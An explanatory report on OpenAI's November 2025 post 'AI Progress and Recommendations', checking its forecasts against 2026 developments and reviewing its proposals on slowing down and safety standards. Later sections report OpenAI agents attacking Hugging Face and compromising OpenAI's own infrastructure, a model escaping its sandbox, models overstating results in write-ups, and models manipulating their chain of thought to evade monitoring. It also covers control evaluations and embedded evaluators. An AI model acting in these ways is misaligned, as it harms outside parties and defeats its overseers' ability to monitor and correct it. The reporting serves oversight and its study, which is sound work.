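# OpenAI's "AI Progress and Recommendations" (November 2025): its forecasts of AI discoveries and its safety proposals

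## What OpenAI published and when

On 6 November 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *AI progress and recommendations*, a blog post of about 1,200 words on where artificial intelligence is heading and how to govern it. In it, OpenAI forecast that AI systems would soon be able to make discoveries, warned that much more powerful systems could do catastrophic harm, and made five recommendations to AI companies and governments.

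The post's author line reads "OpenAI", though chief executive Sam Altman shared it on X, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Issues Warning on AI’s Acceleration From Inside the Fast Lane*. The post gives a few round numbers without data or citations. OpenAI's only stated reason for its main forecast was that its "research progress appears to indicate" it, which nobody outside the company could check. The post is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was right, though it is good evidence of what the company believed and wanted in late 2025.

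"AI Progress and Recommendations" uses several terms without defining them. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Superintelligence is AI that is smarter than people across most tasks that matter. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals and values its developers intend, while control means being able to restrain a system whether or not it is aligned. Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then continue that research.

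Writers define superintelligence differently. Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) describes it as machines more intelligent than the smartest humans. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, placed it far beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as AI that can match human performance at all tasks. The difference matters because OpenAI's firmest statement in the post is that no one should deploy superintelligence without robust alignment and control, and that rule constrains nobody until someone settles which systems it covers.

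### The weeks around the post

On 28 October, nine days before the post, OpenAI completed its recapitalization, a restructuring of its ownership. The company began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit business in 2019. Board chair Taylor (2025) explained in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and held shares in it worth about $130 billion. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. Taylor wrote that OpenAI had made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. He also named "AI resilience" as one of the Foundation's first two causes and compared it to cybersecurity, as OpenAI did again in the November post.

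The deal gave Microsoft, an early investor, 27% of the company, worth around $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, Fortune (2025) reported. It also lifted long-standing restrictions on capital and ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights. Under the earlier partnership, Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025). On 6 November, the same day as OpenAI's post, Suleyman announced a Microsoft team to build what he called humanist superintelligence, meaning systems aimed at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, with limits on their autonomy. He admitted that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people would contain and align a system designed to keep getting smarter than them. His response was to restrict the kind of superintelligence Microsoft would build, but OpenAI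 proposed no such restriction in its post, only a condition on deployment.

The other October announcement bears more directly on the forecasts. On a livestream, also on 28 October, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set targets of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*). In *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, Harvey (2025) described the second as an AI that handles entire research projects on its own. Altman preferred this goal to a date for AGI, a term he called "hugely overloaded" (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*).

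News outlets interpreted the targets differently. TechRadar's writer pictured a better ChatGPT that could read a paper, compare it with other work and suggest next steps. The Information took the automated researcher to be AI that can conduct research to improve itself, long a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. On that reading, the March 2028 target covers a large part of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI published its November post nine days after its leaders announced the targets. It mentioned neither date in the post, but wrote that current systems seem closer to 80% than to 20% of the way to an AI researcher.

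### The argument in order

OpenAI opened with the Turing test of whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. It wrote that people had talked about this milestone for decades, but that daily life "just kept going" after computers passed it. Suleyman made the same observation on the same day, writing that computers had passed the test "without any fanfare".

OpenAI then wrote that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search, although AI systems already beat the smartest humans at some of the hardest intellectual competitions. It called the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it "immense". It also conceded that the systems were "spikey", meaning very strong at some things and poor at others, and had serious weaknesses.

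OpenAI wrote that, within a few years, AI had gone from software engineering tasks that take a person seconds to ones that take more than an hour. It expected AI to handle tasks that take days or weeks soon. It also estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling by a factor of 40 each year. It forecast that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

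OpenAI's forecast for ordinary life is less clear. It wrote that day-to-day life would feel "surprisingly constant" because the way people live has a lot of inertia. One paragraph later, it acknowledged that the economic transition might be very difficult and that the "fundamental socioeconomic contract" might have to change. Both could be true for a while if AI capabilities improve faster than people adopt them. But the only precedent OpenAI gave for this constancy was the Turing test. That precedent is weak because a machine that can do research may change the pace of science, which a machine that can hold a conversation barely affects.

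"AI Progress and Recommendations" lists benefits of AI, including help with people's health, faster drug development and personalised education, before it discusses superintelligence. OpenAI wrote that it treats the risks of superintelligence as "potentially catastrophic". It argued that empirical work on safety and alignment could inform global decisions, including whether the field should slow down as it nears recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also opposed deploying uncontrolled superintelligence, but did not say whether deployment includes use inside a lab, where a system could be doing AI research before any customer sees it.

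Five recommendations follow:

- Frontier labs should agree on shared safety principles, and share safety research, what they learn about new risks and ways to reduce racing.
- Public oversight should match what the systems can do, with little new regulation for AI at about the 2025 level and closer work with governments if superintelligence arrives fast.
- Governments should encourage an "AI resilience ecosystem", a counterpart to the software, standards and emergency teams of cybersecurity.
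- Labs and governments should keep measuring and reporting how AI affects the world.
- Adults should be able to use AI on their own terms, and society should help make the tools widely available.

None of the five carries a deadline, and in none of them did OpenAI bind itself to a specific step.

### First coverage

Many outlets led with the danger. Outlook Business titled its article *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*, and Rediff counted the post among the company's starkest warnings yet. The post uses the word "catastrophic" once, near the middle, in a sentence that begins by describing the upsides as enormous. Capacity, a telecoms trade publication, led with the upsides in *OpenAI predicts major AI breakthroughs by 2028, despite ‘serious weaknesses’* (2025). The word "major" was Capacity's, and OpenAI had written "2028 and beyond" where the headline says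 "by 2028".

The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* pointed out that the post appeared as worries grew about an AI investment bubble, with companies taking on significant debt to build infrastructure in the hope that the promises would come true. The Decoder did not accuse OpenAI of writing for investors. Still, a company with plans for $1.4 trillion of computing has an obvious interest in telling people that existing AI is more capable than the AI they see. The claim may still be true, but that interest is a reason to want the data that OpenAI left out.

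Some accounts went further than the text. Outlook Business credited OpenAI with calling for pre-deployment testing regimes and independent audits. Neither is in the post. The closest it comes is a remark that labs might agree on standards for "AI control evaluations", which test whether safeguards would hold against a model that tries to get around them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East attributed to OpenAI, in quotation marks, a sentence it had not written, saying that no one should deploy such systems until "proven methods" exist. OpenAI had asked for the ability to align and control them robustly, and had not mentioned proof. A reader of these two articles could easily have concluded that OpenAI wanted outside inspection, but in the post it asked for "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on most developers and almost all uses of existing AI.

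*Why Tech Leaders Warn About Superintelligence but Can’t Slow the Race*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had issued their warnings within hours of each other. It also raised the question of why the companies keep building superintelligence if they are unsure it will be safe. Pavan Kushwaha, who runs the cybersecurity firm Kratikal, answered that if one developer pauses, another will continue, perhaps at greater risk to everyone. This is a serious objection to one company stopping alone, but a much weaker objection to slowing the whole field, which is the possibility OpenAI had raised.

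### Individual empowerment

Rediff lists four of OpenAI's five recommendations. It omits individual empowerment, as do The Decoder and Outlook Business. OpenAI gave that recommendation three sentences, which cover two separate ideas, one about freedom and one about access.

*AI Progress and Recommendations* says adults should be free to use AI "on their own terms, within broad bounds defined by society". Altman had been arguing for this for weeks. In mid-October he announced that ChatGPT would soon write erotica for verified adults, on the principle of treating "adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). The company was then under scrutiny for how the chatbot could affect its users. According to The Information, he argued on the October livestream that adults should have more latitude as long as they were not doing something as dangerous as selling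 heroin.

The erotica plan was the first public trial of the principle, and it failed. OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, reported that in September the feature still had no release date and the old restrictions still applied. OpenAI had written that society would define the bounds, but the pushback came from the company's own staff, advisers and investors, and no legislature or public body had to decide anything.

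Since August 2026, under the scheme in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company has automatically placed users in a version with stronger protections if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) had backed legal requirements for age checks that preserve privacy. An adult's freedom now depends partly on a software estimate, because adults wrongly estimated to be under 18 are put under the rules for teenagers.

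OpenAI expected advanced AI to become a "foundational utility" on a par with electricity, clean water or food, but did not say who would pay for access. Two months later, OpenAI gave part of an answer in *AI for self empowerment* (2026), which described a free tier of ChatGPT supported by advertising. OpenAI also wrote there that AI's usefulness scales directly with computing power, and that a typical power user consumes seven times as much computing power as a typical user. This weakens the comparison with clean water, which is much the same from every tap, because people who can afford more computing get a better AI product even if a free tier reaches everyone.

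In March 2026, at an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock in Washington, Altman predicted that OpenAI would sell intelligence "on a meter" and that customers would decide for themselves what to do with it (quoted in IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* described this prospect as nightmarish. By June, OpenAI's ambition had grown. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) recounted at length how electricity reached rural America and made giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" one of OpenAI's three main goals. They argued that broadly distributed power is safer than power held by a few companies, governments or individuals.

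That argument applies to the seller of a utility too. In many countries, electricity and water companies must serve every household in their area, at prices a regulator approves, because customers have nowhere else to go. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI called for affordable access to AI, but it proposed neither a duty to serve nor any control on its prices.

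## The forecast of discoveries, checked against 2026

OpenAI wrote in its November 2025 post, "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries." It was also "pretty confident" that in "2028 and beyond" it would have "systems that can make more significant discoveries", though it added that it "could of course be wrong". In late October, Altman had written on X that OpenAI's systems "may be able to make small new discoveries" in 2026, and that in 2028 "we could be looking at big ones". The post is more confident than Altman was ("expect" rather than "may") but forecasts less ("very small" rather than "small", and "more significant" rather than "big"). Altman was also writing about OpenAI's systems, whereas the post's 2026 forecast is about AI in general, so a rival's discovery would count too.

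Neither version defines a discovery. OpenAI wrote that AI could discover new knowledge "either autonomously, or by making people more effective", which could cover almost any finding by a scientist who uses ChatGPT. It also forecast only that AI would be capable of discoveries, so one good example would be enough to prove it right. Five questions make a stricter test:

- Is the result new?
- Has anyone outside the company verified it?
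- Who chose the problem?
- How much did people steer the AI towards the answer?
- Do specialists think the result matters?

### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a plane. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance within the grid and rescaling the grid so that this distance equals one. For example, 65 is the sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at a distance of √65, which makes about 8n pairs in all. Larger numbers can give more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement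 could do much better. Specifically, for any positive ε, however small, the number of pairs would stay below n to the power 1 + ε once n is large enough.

The grid represents the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. There are many larger number systems of this kind, called number fields, and OpenAI's model used a sequence of them of increasing dimension. The integers of each field form a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions, and the model projected a bounded piece of it onto the plane. In the right fields, a huge number of steps between lattice points have length exactly one after projection. As the dimension f grows, the number of points grows roughly like A to the power f, and the average number of neighbours at distance one grows at least like B to the power f, where A and B are fixed and greater than 1. The average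 number of neighbours is therefore at least a fixed power of the number of points, which Erdős thought impossible.

But other quantities usually grow with the dimension too, and they can cancel the gain. The model avoided this by using infinite class field towers, which are endless sequences of number fields in which those quantities stay small enough not to cancel the gain. Number theorists had known about these towers for decades, but few people had expected them to be useful for a problem about points on a plane.

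In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof, shortened it and generalised it. The nine mathematicians wrote that the model had produced the mathematics in one shot, and that people had then improved the writing with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The exponent in their simplest version exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive amount would disprove the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, then raised the exponent to about 1.014. The best proven upper limit is still 4/3, as Senger (2026) noted in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, so the true exponent is unknown.

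The result is new, and outside experts verified it. OpenAI says that nobody steered the model and that it was a general-purpose model without special training in mathematics. But people chose the problem, which was in a collection of Erdős's questions that OpenAI was using to test the model.

Specialists thought the result mattered. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". Daniel Litt called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. Thomas Bloom was also impressed, but a little less so once he learned that the proof was a counterexample that extended Erdős's own construction. He argued that people had missed it because a mathematician would have had to doubt Erdős, spend a long time on unpromising number fields and know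 the relevant theory. *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, a column from the Mathematical Association of America, likewise credits the AI with patiently applying known methods on the assumption that Erdős was wrong.

Melanie Matchett Wood was more cautious. She thought the right group of experts could have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one, though she saw no particular reason anyone would have. She also noted that one success does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI published success rates for this problem with different amounts of computing power, but its announcement gives no count of the other Erdős problems the model had failed to solve.

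A later experiment suggests that the success was not a fluke of one model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the same problem without internet access and, after 15 rounds of exploration, produced a 22-page draft with the same central approach.

### From counterexamples to proofs

Gowers at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. He expected his relief to be temporary, and it ended about six months later.

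On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, called the two big open problems in optimisation. One solution was another disproof, this time of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron. The disproof passed the proof checker Lean. The other solution was a new algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of trucks. The number of arithmetic steps it needs stays within a reasonable bound, however many digits the input numbers have.

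A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, also appeared in November. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, leaving aside trivial cases. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the counterexample, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

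In mathematics, OpenAI's forecast was too cautious. The unit distance result was far more than a "very small" discovery, and it came in May 2026, while OpenAI had expected "more significant" discoveries only from 2028. But people had posed all of these problems, most of them decades earlier, so the results don't show that AI can find questions worth asking. At the release of GPT-5.5 that year, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

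The natural sciences have no example as clear. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The system's function was still unknown in early October, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

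This find does much worse on the five questions. Scientists dispute whether it was new and how far people steered it, and nobody can judge its importance until they know what the enzymes do. Part of the contrast with mathematics is that a mathematician or a computer can verify a proof from the text alone, while checking what an enzyme does requires laboratory work.

### "80% of the way to an AI researcher"

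OpenAI based this estimate on AI's success in competitions and did not say what the estimate measured. A competition problem is known to have a solution that a good contestant can find in a few hours. Researchers have no such assurance, and much of their skill is in choosing which problems are worth a year of work.

Scores on problems with known answers have since become almost perfect. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Scores were lower on tests closer to a researcher's job. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and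 Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, although the best recent models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Hong (2026) of Epoch AI tried six models on the organisation's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

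*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports contrary evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result if models are better at choosing the next experiment within a given task than at inventing a new method.

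AI can also greatly speed up research without being a complete researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated recent progress at Anthropic to be about twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

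Nobody can show whether the 80% figure was right without a way to measure it. But the remaining 20% may be the hardest part of the job if it includes choosing the problem and coming up with the idea.

### Tasks that take days or weeks

OpenAI's claim that AI would soon go from software tasks that take a person "more than an hour" to ones that take "days or weeks" is easier to check, because METR measures the length of tasks AI models can do. It pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

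METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so "more than an hour" was accurate and even modest. A horizon of two eight-hour working days would be about seven times as long, or 2.8 doublings. Counting from GPT-5's release, models would reach it in April 2027 at METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months, or in July 2026 at one doubling every four months.

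The faster rate was closer. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that there were too few long tasks to tell the best models apart. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

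METR added much longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report by The Information cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The same report gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on an earlier update, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but these figures show no slowdown yet.

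Statisticians have found that the trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the early progress looks more impressive than it was. Above half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the step from two hours to 16 is not affected in the same way.

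Reliability matters more for practical use. A model that succeeds half the time will finish three such tasks in a row only about one time in eight, if each attempt is independent. At 80% reliability, it will finish all three about half the time. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) therefore prefers METR's 80% horizon. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons estimated from METR's trend with those for work inside the labs. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's forecast of "days or weeks" has come true for well-specified software tasks, but Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt that it has come true for ordinary work.

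### The falling price of intelligence

If costs fall 40-fold each year, as OpenAI estimated, work that costs $100 today would cost $2.50 after one year and about 6 cents after two.

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) made similar estimates for Epoch AI in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, the same figure OpenAI used. But across tests and levels of performance, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. After a year, the $100 job would cost about $11 at the slowest rate and 11 cents at the fastest. OpenAI's figure is reasonable as a rough middle value but a poor guide to the price of any particular task.

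Total spending can rise even as these prices fall. If a unit of work becomes 40 times cheaper and people buy 100 times as much, they spend two and a half times as much. They also tend to move to newer models, which may work through a problem at greater length or try it several times. Kirgis noted in March 2026 that scores on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine learning tasks, had kept improving, but that the average cost of a run had risen sharply, with the top models at $2 to $8. The increase is not inevitable, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro performed about as well as its rivals without the same rise in cost. But a laboratory that wants new discoveries will usually want this year's best model, and OpenAI's 40-fold figure describes the falling price of last year's abilities.

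### A "surprisingly constant" daily life

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, responded to the post a week later. He called it absurd to forecast both rapid progress in AI and a daily life that hardly changes, and pointed out that OpenAI itself was trying to build superintelligence. His objection is strong against a promise about the long run, but the evidence from the first year is more favorable to OpenAI.

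Employment is one place where a change in daily life should show up. In their August study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread displacement of workers in the United States, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, Head Topics (2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests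 that something else contributed. Most people who already had a job in 2026 could reasonably agree with OpenAI that little had changed, but a graduate looking for a first office job might not.

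## Slowing before self-improvement, shared standards and reporting

OpenAI mentioned slowing down only once in its November 2025 post. It wrote that empirical research on safety and alignment could help with global decisions, such as "whether the whole field should slow development to more carefully study these systems" as they approach recursive self-improvement (RSI). OpenAI did not ask anyone to slow down, though Outlook Business described the post as a "public plea" for precaution. It asked for research that might inform the decision, but did not say who would decide or what evidence would settle the question.

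The missing trigger for slowing down is a serious gap because recursive self-improvement will probably arrive gradually. A lab could automate a tenth of its research, then a quarter, then half, without crossing an obvious line, so it can always wait for more evidence. If AI is speeding up research in the meantime, each month of waiting also adds more risk than the last.

### The conflict with OpenAI's own targets

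OpenAI urged caution about recursive self-improvement nine days after its leaders had set dates for automating AI research. It seems odd to work towards self-improving AI on a schedule if the field may need to slow down before reaching it.

Altman and Pachocki gave the company's reply in their June 2026 plan. They argued that alignment is itself a hard research problem, and that OpenAI's researchers will need AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes alongside them. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's site, Pachocki (2026) supported this with examples of safety methods that came out of general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, was key to early AI assistants. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, became possible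 only when labs built models that reason in writing.

Pachocki also gave a competitive reason for directing OpenAI's research towards RSI, saying he believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier. This reason would hold even if automated researchers never helped with alignment, so safety cannot fully explain the schedule.

Some of his other observations count against the reply. He wrote that present training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Alignment is very hard to measure, because what matters most is how a model behaves when it believes nobody is watching. Automated researchers might therefore speed up capabilities work more than alignment work. He also reported that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing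 their reasoning down.

OpenAI conceded in *Research acceleration* (2026), published the same day as Pachocki's essay, that it "cannot assume" safety work will keep pace. The examples make a reasonable case that alignment research will need help from AI, but they do not show that the help will be enough or that it has to arrive by March 2028.

### From a possible slowdown to a recommended one

In their June plan, Altman and Pachocki backed an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed". This went further than OpenAI's November proposal because it gave the decision to an institution. But they still did not say what would trigger a slowdown, which countries would belong, or what the organisation could force a lab to do. In the same plan, they wrote that AI might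 be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside its staff. That is a softer target than the "true automated AI researcher" of October 2025.

In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other labs published a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counted 1,134 signers. The statement is better evidence of concern inside the labs than a company post, because the signers were asking for limits on their own work. By asking the government for help, they also addressed the usual objection to a pause, that a lab that stops alone only falls behind its competitors.

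Pachocki went further in September, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards exist. He wanted those standards to be mandatory and enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. As a rough trigger for slowing down, he proposed that labs scale up only as far as their confidence in safety allows, and he expected monitoring to be the bottleneck.

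The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* contrasted the essay with OpenAI's other post that day, in which the company reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, three days earlier.

### The training pause of summer 2026

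OpenAI had already tried slowing its own work. Over the summer, its autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Pachocki, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but did other things that were clearly outside their task. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments and then restored it under much tighter restrictions. For about two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores) on the latest models it meant to release.

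*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in TIME, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Dupré, 2026) attributed the pause to security and alignment concerns. OpenAI wrote that the pause "did not halt all research" and gave figures for how much continued.

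On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, a category in its rules for dangerous abilities, and restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the following week, just after the two-week pause, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%. But the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

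These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed. If they had been using 100 chips and the other models about 293, Astra-class models would have lost 59 chips and the others would have gained 50, reducing total use by about 2%.

Whether the restriction worked depends on its purpose. If OpenAI wanted to keep a potentially dangerous model in a secure environment, moving researchers to other models did not undermine that goal. But if a government or a group of labs wanted to slow AI progress as a whole, restricting one class of model would achieve little, because researchers would find other uses for the chips. An agreement would have to cover total computing power or limit how labs use the computing power it frees. OpenAI similarly wrote that discussions about pace should include how best to use computing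 power that falls under new controls. One possibility is to reserve it for safety research.

The data cover one week at one company, and some of the increase in other work might have happened anyway. OpenAI said only that the pattern was "consistent with substitution", but added that researchers had described finding other uses for the chips.

### Building codes and rival labs

OpenAI's first recommendation in November 2025 was that frontier labs agree on safety principles and share research, news of new risks and ways to reduce racing. Its most specific suggestion was a set of standards for control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold against a model that resists them. OpenAI compared the process to the development of building codes and fire standards, which it said had saved "countless lives".

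Building codes save lives because they are law. Builders cannot opt out, and an independent inspector can stop construction or keep people from moving in. OpenAI was describing an agreement among competitors, with no inspector and no penalty. Each lab would have a reason to break the agreement quietly if it thought its rivals might do the same.

The comparison works better as a description of how codes begin. In the United States, private organisations write many of the model codes, which states and cities then adopt as law. Labs could draft safety standards in the same way, since they know the most about their systems. OpenAI did not include legal adoption under this recommendation in November 2025, but Pachocki did ten months later, when he asked for mandatory safety bars.

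### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside testers need access to a model while it is being developed. They have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The incident also shows why the unclear meaning of "deploy" in OpenAI's rule on superintelligence matters, since a model can do harm before its developer releases it.

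On 12 September, after Anthropic had announced a similar plan, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The company described the first version in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI, checking whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.
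- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on whether OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, meaning tricks that earn a high score without doing the task (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
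- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

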